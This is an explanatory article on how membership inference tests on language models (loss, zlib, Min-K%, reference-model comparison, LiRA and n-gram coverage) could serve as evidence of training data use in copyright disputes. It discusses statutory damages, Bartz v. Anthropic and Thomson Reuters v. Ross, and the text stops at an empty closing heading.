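# Document-level and sequence-level evidence of training data use in copyright law

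## Copyright, model training and tests for training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained on enormous quantities of text, much of it under copyright. Authors, news publishers and music companies have sued developers for using their works without a licence. An owner who sues has to tie the claim to a particular work, but developers have grown reluctant to disclose what they trained on. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, pointed out that OpenAI released no information about GPT-4's training data, and that Meta gave details for the first LLaMA model but not for LLaMA 2. Owners and researchers have therefore looked for evidence that a work was used in training by examining how the finished models behave.

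Technical evidence of training data use usually covers much less text than the copyright claim. In a case about a novel, the court has to decide whether the developer copied the book, but the usual test measures whether a passage of about 200 words is unusually easy for the model to predict. *SoK*, a research review by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), found that most studies test excerpts of 256 tokens or fewer, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. A 256-token excerpt is about a quarter of one per cent of a 100,000-token book, and some books are longer.

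Part of the mismatch comes from the field's origins in privacy research. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who helped lead the first papers to show that models can output their training text word for word, has warned lawyers about citing that work. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) explained that his group was looking for phone numbers and addresses, which have no expressive content, and that it reported the minimum a model had memorised without estimating the typical amount. One of the papers recovered 600 training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The group had managed to check only 1,800 candidates by hand, and a third of them were memorised, but some readers took 600 as the total.

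### What a copyright claim requires

Section 102(a) of the United States copyright statute protects "original works of authorship" in any tangible medium. A work is separate from the objects that carry it. govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines literary works as works expressed in words or numbers, whatever the physical object, so a novel is the same work in a hardback, a paperback and a text file. Copies are the objects that hold a work in a form stable enough for a person to perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine, for more than a "transitory duration". A hard drive with the novel on it is therefore a copy. One object can also hold many works, as a newspaper issue does when each article in it is an independent work.

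A copyright claimant in the United States must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) applies it to model training. "Copying" here is shorthand for infringing any of the owner's exclusive rights. The most important of these for training is the reproduction right, the exclusive right to make copies of the work. It covers parts of a work and substantially similar versions, but not unoriginal elements such as the bare facts in a news story, which anyone may take.

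Developers copy text when they download it, move it between storage systems, convert it to other formats and save filtered versions. For training, they load the dataset onto faster storage, and the software holds portions of each work in memory while it processes them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's analysis, whether those momentary copies in memory last long enough to infringe depends on the hardware and software. The finished model may also contain copies if it has memorised protected text. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not cancel the earlier copying. Because much of the copying at issue takes place on the developer's machines before the model is finished, a test on the finished model can support only an inference about that copying.

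European Union law defines the reproduction right broadly. The governing directive, as quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction", in whole or in part.

In the United States, the fair use defence can make unlicensed copying lawful. Courts assess it using four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The European Union's text-and-data-mining exception allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, but it does not cover commercial use if the owner has validly opted out.

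Neither rule applies until there is some reason to think that the developer used the work, and a current European case depends partly on that point. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who proposes an answer before the judges decide, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers that training involves acts of reproduction and that the mining exception generally permits them. But he advised the Court to decline the training questions as hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of the kind that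 the press publishers' right covers. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule, and Szpunar cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

### From a published text to a training sequence

Developers collect text by running web crawlers or using Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. They also license some material, and some developers have used pirate libraries. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Books3 became part of the Pile, a public dataset built from 22 collections and used to train several models.

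Automated filters then discard low-quality pages and duplicates. Cleaning programs strip out navigation buttons and "read more" links, and sometimes the lines that name the author or copyright owner. When developers combine their sources, they often sample more heavily from the ones they value most, which puts duplicates back in. The text that reaches the model can therefore differ from the published version, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether the model was trained on a work once, several times or only in part.

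Next, a program called a tokeniser converts the text into numbers, one for each token. Training examples have a maximum length, called the context window, which was 512 tokens for OpenAI's first GPT model. For Llama 3, Meta used examples of roughly 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Engineers split documents that are too long and commonly combine several short ones to fill an example. A novel of 100,000 tokens, cut every 4,096 tokens, becomes 25 sequences. The training calculation ordinarily includes no record that these sequences come from the same book.

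During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, where the adjustment raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". The software repeats this process across vast numbers of texts. Training is meant to produce a general model of language, but the adjustments sometimes leave a detectable trace of a particular text.

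Developers usually train a model in stages, first on bulk text and then on smaller, more carefully chosen sets, and a different company may carry out the later stages. For example, after Meta published the weights of Llama 3, Perplexity and Nvidia trained further models from them. Evidence that a model was trained on a text therefore may not show which company used the text.

### Loss

Most tests for training data start from the quantity that training reduces, called the loss. For a sequence *s* of *n* tokens, it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually occur:

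L(s) = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Here p(t₂ | t₁) means the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −2.08. Their average is −1.21, so the loss is 1.21. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11, and a probability of 1 for every token would give a loss of zero.

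Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so a low loss on a passage is a hint that the passage was there. The hint is weak by itself, because any capable model can easily predict a proverb or a standard legal notice. Missing context is another problem, which Meeus and colleagues raise in their review. In training, a passage from the middle of a chapter normally comes after the text that precedes it in the book. If an examiner scores the passage alone, the loss may be weaker evidence of whether the book was in the training data.

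### Membership inference at three levels

Membership inference means inferring from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The idea came from genetics, where researchers used statistical tests to determine whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture from many people. A text in the training data is called a member, and any other text a non-member. A test gives each text a membership score, and a higher score is stronger evidence of membership. The simplest score is the model's loss on the text with its sign reversed. The examiner picks a threshold and classifies every text that scores at or above it as a member.

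Sequence-level evidence concerns whether a short run of consecutive text was in the training data. Meeus and colleagues formally define a sequence as a member if any training document contains it. This is awkward for copyright because if a reviewer quoted a paragraph of a novel and the developer trained on the review, the paragraph is a member even though the developer may never have had the novel.

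Document-level inference concerns a whole text from one identifiable source, such as an article or a book. Meeus, Jain and colleagues introduced this task for large language models in 2023. Their method works through the document in consecutive pieces, collects the model's probability for each token and combines the results into one decision. Document-level inference comes much closer to a copyright owner's claim, but does not quite match it, because the work may have entered the training data through a different edition or file from the one tested.

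A collection-level test, which researchers often call dataset inference, examines a set of documents together, such as a publisher's catalogue. Pooling many texts can reveal a signal too weak to detect in any one of them. But a positive result for the catalogue does not show which of its books the developer used.

### How to read a test's error rates

To measure how well a test works, researchers run it on texts that they know, or have good grounds to assume, were or were not in the training data. The table below shows the results a test might give for 100 member and 100 non-member books. The figures are rounded from the result that Meeus and colleagues reported in 2023 for books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly public-domain texts.

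| | Scored as member | Scored as non-member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Non-members | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test identifies as members, here 64 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it identifies as members, here 10 per cent. The test would therefore support a false accusation for ten of the hundred books that the developer never used. A higher threshold would reduce that number, but the test would then miss more of the books that the developer did use.

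Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. The 100 members and 100 non-members form 10,000 pairs. An AUC of 0.856, the 2023 figure for books, means that the member has the higher score in about 8,560 of them, while an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A test can have a high AUC and still wrongly flag too many non-members at any useful threshold, so papers also give the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. For academic papers, the same method reached an AUC of 0.678 and identified only 19.5 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. Meeus and colleagues later added a note that the result for books may reflect differences between the two sets of books that are unrelated to what the model memorised.

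These rates describe a test across many texts. For one disputed text, an examiner can calculate a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the text was not in the training data. Suppose a disputed novel scores 2.3 and 3 of the 100 known non-members score 2.3 or more. Counting the novel itself among the texts, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.04. With 100 non-members, it cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01, however high the novel scores. The calculation holds only if the novel would have been as likely as any of the 100 to get the highest score had the developer not used it. The p-value of 0.04 is not the probability that the developer left the novel out, which also depends on how often members score 2.3 or more and on the other evidence in the case.

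## Why copyright claims are counted by the work

In the United States, a copyright owner must identify the work to prove copying. The right to sue and the amount of damages are also determined work by work, and both depend on what the owner has registered with the Copyright Office.

### Registration and statutory damages

An author owns the copyright in a text as soon as they write it down. But under section 411(a) of the copyright statute, the owner of a "United States work" generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to register it. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that applying for registration is not enough. Most works first published abroad are exempt, so a British novelist whose book came out only in London could sue in an American court without registering it.

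Section 412 has no such exemption. It rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees if the infringement began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication. Statutory damages fall within a range set by Congress, and the owner can receive them without proving financial loss. An owner who registered too late can still claim actual damages, meaning the money lost through the infringement and any profits the infringer made from it. Those sums are hard to calculate for one book among the millions in a training set.

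Section 504(c) ordinarily sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing. The owner receives one award per work for all the infringements in the lawsuit. A developer that downloaded a novel, converted the file and then copied it onto a dozen training machines would owe one award for the novel.

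When statutory damages are calculated, "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". A compilation brings together existing material, as an anthology does, and a derivative work adapts an earlier one, as a translation does. Courts differ on how to apply the rule. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers New York allowed only one award per music album, because the owners had issued the songs as albums. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, gives weight to whether each item has its own economic value. In *Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton Broadcasting* (1997), it counted each episode of a television series as a separate work. A book of short stories could therefore bring one award in New York and several in California.

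### The list of works in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

These rules determined who could take part in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors against the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded Books3, about five million files from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen), and about two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In July 2025 Judge William Alsup had to decide whether the copyright owners of all these books could sue together.

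The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) approved a class covering only books in LibGen and PiLiMi. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN, the standard book identification number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The five-year limit is there because courts presume such registrations to be valid. The other timing requirement follows section 412, so every class member could claim statutory damages.

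Alsup made the class conditional on a list in which the plaintiffs gave each book's title, author, publisher, registration number, registered author and claimant, and ISBN or ASIN. They had to leave out any book for which the pirate library had supplied only an empty file. Multiple files of the same book shared one entry. Anthropic had obtained two copies of Charles Graeber's *The Good Nurse* from LibGen and a third from Books3, but Graeber could recover for the book only once.

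Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3 because its files were too hard to match to works. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues, but Books3 had only file names, some as uninformative as "math". Even a correct title and author could fit several editions, such as abridged or annotated versions of a classic, each a different copyrighted work. 1,284 of the files were empty, and about 3,750 contained only part of a book. Nobody disputed that Anthropic had downloaded the collection, and the plaintiffs had the text of most of the books, but they had no efficient way to connect it to registrations.

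The parties agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then the list had 482,460 works, about one for every 14 or 15 files that Anthropic had downloaded from the two libraries. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, four times the $750 minimum. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 per cent.

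According to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November 2026, at about 70 per cent of each work's award. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed to the Ninth Circuit over their exclusion from the attorney fees.

Under the Anthropic settlement, an owner's payment can depend heavily on how the books were registered. Courthouse News reported in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* that a class member told the judge she had registered 40 separately published novels under a single group registration number. The settlement treated each registration number as one work. At $3,000 per work, she would receive about $3,000 for all 40 novels, compared with $120,000 if each had its own entry. Judge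 Martínez-Olguín overruled the objections about group registrations because only works on the list were in the class. The release of claims also covers only listed works, so owners of unlisted books keep whatever claims they had.

### Disputes over ownership and licences

Identifying a work does not establish who owns its copyright. A publisher may hold the exclusive right to reproduce a book while the author receives royalties, in which case both can sue. Andrea Bartz, the novelist for whom the case is named, had transferred her rights to a company she owns, so Alsup appointed the company to represent the class in her place.

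Anthropic argued that questions like these would overwhelm a class action. Alsup expected few real disputes, because authors and publishers do business together and have reason to settle their differences. He also required every claimant to notify anyone else with an interest in the book, and limited recovery to one payment per work, no matter how many people held rights in it. Under the settlement, a neutral official called a special master resolves any dispute that a work's owners cannot settle themselves.

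Google raised both ownership and licences when it opposed a proposed class of writers and visual artists in another case in the same federal district. If the owner of a registered work gave Google permission to copy it, the copying was lawful, and neither the registration nor a test on the model would reveal that permission. In *Bartz* the files came from pirate libraries, and Anthropic's objections were about who owned the books and whether the plaintiffs could identify them.

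### Copying less than a whole work

Courts count claims by the work, but a developer can infringe by copying only part of a work. The leading European case, *Infopaq* (2009), concerned a Danish media-monitoring company that scanned newspaper articles, searched them for its customers' keywords and stored each keyword with the five words on either side, making an 11-word extract. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that storing such an extract can be a partial reproduction if the extract expresses the author's own intellectual creation. It left the Danish court to decide whether these extracts did.

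In the United Kingdom, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers copying the whole work or "any substantial part of it". Judges look at the quality of what the defendant took more than its length. In *Newspaper Licensing Agency v. Meltwater* (2011), which involved another media-monitoring service, the Court of Appeal accepted that a newspaper headline could be a literary work in its own right and that a short extract could be a substantial part of an article.

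American courts ask whether the defendant actually copied the work and, if so, whether the result is substantially similar to the work's protected expression. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had taken 300 to 400 words from former president Gerald Ford's memoirs. Alsup cited the case in *Bartz*, where Anthropic had argued that some of its downloads were incomplete and the copying therefore trivial. He answered that "stealing a page of a copyrighted work is still a violation".

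Very small amounts of text can therefore sometimes infringe. Eleven words are about 14 tokens, which gives a membership test little to measure. Ford's 300 to 400 words would be about 400 to 500 tokens, longer than the passages in most published tests. But a passage long enough to test may contain little that copyright protects. For example, a page of a biography might consist mainly of dates and quotations from old letters. A high score on that page could help show that the developer had the book, but the owner would still have to show copying of the author's own expression.

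### The headnotes in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the clearest example of a court comparing very short works one at a time. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. The editors try to keep each one to 800 characters. Ross Intelligence, a new competitor, was building a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from opinions. The search engine was not a generative language model.

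To train the system, Ross bought about 25,000 memos from a company called LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The memos' drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement, and the court had to decide whether the drafters had copied the questions' wording from the headnotes or from the opinions, which anyone may use.

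In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), ruled that each headnote is an individual copyrightable work. He compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes an original work by choosing which parts of a block of marble to cut away. On this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is original, because the editor chose which words to quote. Two years earlier, he had thought originality depended on how much the headnote's wording overlapped with the opinion's.

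Ross had asked for judgment in its favour on 21,787 headnotes, and Thomson Reuters had asked for judgment on two smaller batches. Bibas left the first of Thomson Reuters's batches, 5,367 headnotes, for trial. Thomson Reuters had relied on Ross's failure to list those headnotes as close quotations of opinions. That failure implied at most that the headnotes differed from the opinions. It did not show whether the memo questions had copied the headnotes.

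For the second batch, which had 2,830 headnotes, Bibas compared each memo question with the headnote and the opinion. Everyone agreed that LegalEase had access to Westlaw, and a question that resembled the headnote more than the opinion was strong circumstantial evidence of copying. He found copying and substantial similarity for the 2,243 headnotes (79 per cent) on which he thought no reasonable jury could disagree. The others had to go to trial.

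Bibas used the opinions as a baseline, because a question drafted from the opinion alone should have been at least as close to the opinion's wording as to the headnote's. Known non-members provide a similar baseline in a membership test. But Bibas could read the documents he was comparing, so he did not have to infer anything from the behaviour of the finished search engine.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, upheld the judgment on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, described how Bibas had arrived at 2,243. The court did not need to review the comparisons, because Ross did not contest on appeal that LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied headnotes. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not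 fair use.

Whether such short texts should count as works remains controversial. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reported that Ross argued on appeal that the headnotes were not copyrightable. A supporting brief from outside parties, *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), argued that individual headnotes lack originality and that the merger doctrine excludes them from protection. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a form of words if there are very few ways to express the idea behind it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for getting merger wrong. This objection is stronger for shorter and more factual texts, since there are fewer ways to state a rule of law accurately in a sentence than to write a chapter about it.

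Bibas also left open which unit to use for damages. Thomson Reuters had registered Westlaw's content as compilations. If it based its claim on individual headnotes, a jury might first have to decide which of them the registrations covered, and the parties already disagreed about 554. If Thomson Reuters sought statutory damages and each of the 2,243 headnotes counted separately, the ordinary minimum would be 2,243 × $750, or about $1.68 million. If a court treated them all as parts of one compilation, the maximum would be $150,000, even for wilful infringement. A court can therefore treat a headnote as a work when deciding infringement but count it as only part of a work when calculating damages.

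### How works, documents and sequences differ

A 100,000-word novel in English is about 130,000 tokens, at a typical rate of 1.3 tokens per word. It fills 63 sequences of 2,048 tokens and part of a 64th. Each full sequence holds about 1,575 words, or five to six printed pages. Because the novel is one work, its owner could receive only one statutory award whether an examiner's test scored all 64 sequences as members or only three, but three would be much weaker evidence that the developer had copied the novel.

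A headnote of 800 characters is about 130 words, or roughly 175 tokens, so one sequence of 2,048 tokens could hold eleven complete headnotes. If Bibas was right that each headnote is a separate work, that sequence would contain eleven works. A high score for the whole sequence would not show which of them the developer had used, so an examiner would need to score each one separately.

The table compares the number of works with the number of documents in some common situations. It assumes that the owner registered in time and sues one developer in one case.

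| What the developer has | Works | Documents | Statutory awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file of a novel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three files of the same novel | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One file of an anthology with 12 stories | 12, plus the anthology as a compilation | 1 | 1 or more, depending on the court and who owns the stories |
| One news agency story on 200 websites | 1 | 200 | 1 |

Anthologies are difficult because different people often own the parts. The editor or publisher may own the selection and arrangement, while each author owns a story. A document-level test that identifies the file as part of the training data supports an inference about every story in it, provided that the examiner knows what the developer's file contained. If the examiner tested passages from only two of twelve stories, the other ten authors would have to assume that the file included theirs. If an author's story also appeared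 in a magazine, the developer may have used the magazine and never had the anthology.

Publishers normally give the hardback and the paperback of a novel different ISBNs, so a list of ISBNs can contain more entries than there are works. A revised or annotated edition, however, is a separate, derivative work, and its copyright covers only the new material. If a passage appears in both the original and the revised edition, a high score on it cannot show which one the developer copied. To make a case about the revised edition, the examiner would have to test passages that the author changed or added, which may be few and short.

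A document can contain an excerpt from a work without being a copy of the whole work. Reviewers quote passages, for example, and publishers put whole opening chapters online as samples. A developer who trained only on a sample chapter may still infringe under the rules on partial copying, but the owner's case would then concern the excerpt. It would raise different questions about permission and fair use than a case about a pirated copy of the whole book.

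News agencies sell the same story to many publications, which may change the headline or cut the last paragraphs. The agency then has one work in hundreds of slightly different documents, and its claim does not depend on which website the developer copied. A newspaper that ran the story under a non-exclusive licence has no claim for it, even if the developer took the text from that newspaper's site. A newspaper testing its archive as a collection should therefore remove the agency stories first, because part of a positive result may otherwise come from articles it does not own.

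## Tests on a single sequence of text

Most tests on a single sequence combine the probabilities that the model assigns to the sequence's tokens into one membership score. They differ mainly in how they try to distinguish passages that the developer used for training from passages that are easy to predict anyway.

The examiner needs only the token probabilities for this, not the model's weights. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this gray-box access. With white-box access the examiner can also inspect the model's internals, and with black-box access they see only the text the model generates. Some papers instead describe access to token probabilities as black-box or white-box. Anyone with suitable hardware can calculate the probabilities for a model whose weights are public, such as LLaMA, but commercial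 services often withhold them.

### Loss and zlib

The simplest score is the loss with its sign reversed:

S_loss(x) = −L(x)

Repetitive text has a low loss whether or not the developer used it. To allow for this, Carlini's group, in its study of GPT-2, divided the loss by the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program:

S_zlib(x) = −L(x) / zlib(x)

Suppose two passages of 200 words both have a loss of 2.0, but zlib compresses one to 700 bytes and the other to 400. Their scores are about −0.003 and −0.005. The first passage scores higher because it is less repetitive, so repetition explains less of its low loss. The correction is crude because zlib measures only repetition within the passage. A stock phrase that appears on thousands of websites compresses no better than a new one of similar length and spelling.

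### Min-K% and Min-K%++

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words, and that training on the text makes those words less improbable. Their Min-K% score is the average log probability of the k per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

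Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the selected tokens, and E is the number of them. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and chose 20.

The table gives invented probabilities for the sentence "The ferry left at dusk", treating each word as one token.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| ferry | 0.01 | −4.61 |
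| left | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| at | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| dusk | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The logarithms average −2.44, so the loss is 2.44 and the loss score is −2.44. Twenty per cent of five tokens is one token, so the Min-K% score is the logarithm for "ferry", −4.61. If training on the sentence raises the probability of "ferry" to 0.10 and changes nothing else, the loss score rises by 0.46, to −1.98. The Min-K% score rises by 1.61, to −3.00, because "dusk" is now the least probable token. A larger rise does not guarantee a better test, because the logarithms for the rarest words also vary more between unseen texts.

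Min-K%++ adjusts for how uncertain the model was at each point. Before picking the lowest tokens, it converts each log probability into a standardised score, which *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives as:

z(xₜ) = [log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μ] / σ

Here μ is the average log probability of a token drawn at random from the model's own predictions for that position, and σ is the standard deviation. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) describes the final score as the average of z over the k per cent of tokens with the lowest z. Many words can follow "The", so μ might be −6 and σ 2 there. "Ferry" would then get a z of about +0.7, because its log probability is above μ. If μ were −2 and σ were 1 after "The ferry left at", "dusk" would get −1.0 and count as more surprising than "ferry". The examiner needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary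 to calculate μ and σ, which is more than the other scores require.

Ke and colleagues published a method based on a similar principle in September 2026. It subtracts a multiple of the model's average uncertainty from the loss and skips tokens that have already appeared in the passage. It improved the average AUC by at most 3.5 per cent over earlier scores.

### Comparison with a reference model

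Another way to judge whether a passage is easy to predict is to score it with a second model that was not trained on it:

S_ref(x) = L_ref(x) − L(x)

The score is a passage's loss under the reference model minus its loss under the model in question. A proverb with a loss of 0.5 under both models scores zero, while a disputed passage with a loss of 2.6 under the reference model and 2.1 under the model in question scores 0.5. The examiner needs token probabilities from both models.

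A suitable reference model is hard to find. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reference model's training data should be of the same kind as the disputed model's but largely separate from it. Developers all collect as much of the web as they can, so their datasets overlap. If the reference model also learned from the passage, the subtraction removes the evidence.

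Choosing a reference model is easier when a company has further trained a model that someone else published, because the published model can serve as the reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) relies on this arrangement. The comparison would cover only the later stage of training, so it would miss a work that was already in the original developer's data.

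### Results on comparable texts

Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% on Wikipedia articles and 0.88 on passages from books. But in both cases the non-members were newer than the members, so the test may have partly detected the age of the text. The same problem affects the AUCs of up to 0.8 that Meeus and colleagues found in other early studies.

In 2024, Duan and colleagues removed this difference. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside some documents for testing. Duan and colleagues drew members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion of the same sources, after a further check for duplicates. The texts were up to 200 words long. The table shows the AUCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters (weights).

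| Test | Wikipedia | PubMed Central (medical papers) | GitHub (computer code) | Whole Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.690 | 0.515 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.521 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.558 |

Every test had an AUC below 0.6 on every source except computer code. The reference-model test did best overall, but its AUC on the whole Pile was 0.558, which is close to chance. A court could not safely decide from such a score whether a developer had used a particular article.

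The results are poor partly because each text has so little influence on the model. Developers typically train on most of their bulk text only about once, and a 250-token passage is one part in four billion of a trillion-token dataset. Ke and colleagues derived a lower bound on the average difference in loss between members and non-members, under idealised assumptions. The main term of this bound halves when the number of training documents doubles, although the actual difference may be larger.

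Experiments also show that a text is harder to detect when it is mixed into more training data. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) describes further training of a small Pythia model on sets of 500 texts mixed into other material. Min-K%++ was the best of the tests tried when the other material came to 500 million tokens, but it did no better than chance at 5 billion. Duan and colleagues found that AUCs rose roughly in line with the number of times a model went through its training data, so a book should be easier to detect if the developer included several copies of it instead of one.

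The other reason is that unseen prose resembles the training data. Duan and colleagues split the Pile's non-members into overlapping runs of seven words and searched for each run in the training set. On average, they found 32.5 per cent of the runs in a Wikipedia article and 62.3 per cent of the runs in a document from FreeLaw, the Pile's collection of court opinions. A model can therefore have learned much of a text's wording from other documents.

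### Stronger tests and individual decisions

Duan and colleagues' results could mean that the tests were too crude, or that the models retained too little of any one text for even a better test to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which uses many reference models instead of one.

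They took a large pool of web pages and trained each reference model on a random half of it. For any given page, about half of the reference models had therefore learned from it and half had not. LiRA records the loss of every reference model on the page and fits one curve to the losses of the models that had the page and another to the losses of those that did not. It then compares the two curves at s, the disputed model's own loss on the page:

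Λ(x) = p_IN(s) / p_OUT(s)

The result is a likelihood ratio. A value of 3 means the observed loss is three times as probable if the page was in the training data as if it was not.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and generally used 128 of them for each test. When they trained models with a single pass through an amount of text suited to their size, the AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The largest model's AUC, 0.553, was among the lowest. One smaller model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through its data to 0.797 after ten. Better tests can therefore detect something that tests needing less computation miss. Under ordinary training conditions, however, the evidence remains weak even for an examiner who can train comparable models on the same kind of data, which a claimant suing a commercial developer could rarely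 do.

In the same study, Hayes and colleagues also examined how reliable the decisions on individual texts were. They trained one model design 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the order of the texts. The overall AUC stayed close to 0.752. But at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the decisions for about 18 per cent of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, with the test positive for around half of the 127 models and negative for the other half. This may be partly because texts that come up late in training are generally easier to detect.

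A claimant's result for a passage can therefore depend on how the developer happened to shuffle its data. This instability does not itself increase false accusations, because the threshold still limits them to 2 per cent of non-members. But Hayes and colleagues argue that even a correct positive result is unreliable evidence about a text if repeating the training would have reversed it.

### Testing a model from its output alone

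Many claimants can use a disputed model only through a commercial service that returns text without token probabilities, so they cannot calculate any of the scores above. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this situation. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens.

The examiner gives the model the first half of a passage and asks it to continue, usually 50 or 100 times. A program then compares each continuation with the real second half and calculates its coverage:

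Coverage = (tokens of the real second half that lie in a matching run of at least n tokens) / (all tokens of the real second half)

Suppose the second half has 100 tokens and n is 5. If a continuation reproduces one run of nine tokens and another of six, its coverage is 15/100, or 0.15. The membership score is the highest coverage among all the continuations. Short matches count as well as long ones, so the test can give a positive result even when the model never recites a whole paragraph.

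The coverage test reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on passages from books, where the non-members were again newer than the members. For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.84 on old and new Wikipedia articles about different subjects, but fell to 0.57 when Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles. For the Pythia models, it was 0.53 or 0.54 on members and non-members from the Pile, slightly below the 0.54 to 0.56 obtained using loss. The coverage test therefore lets claimants examine models that they could not otherwise test, but the signal is still weak.

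Another drawback of relying on a commercial service is that the developer can withdraw the model. Shi and colleagues ran their book tests on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI later retired. Unless OpenAI supplies the old model, another expert cannot check those results. A claimant can save the continuations from a coverage test, but an opposing expert would still need the model to test different passages or repeat the sampling.

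### What a single result can support

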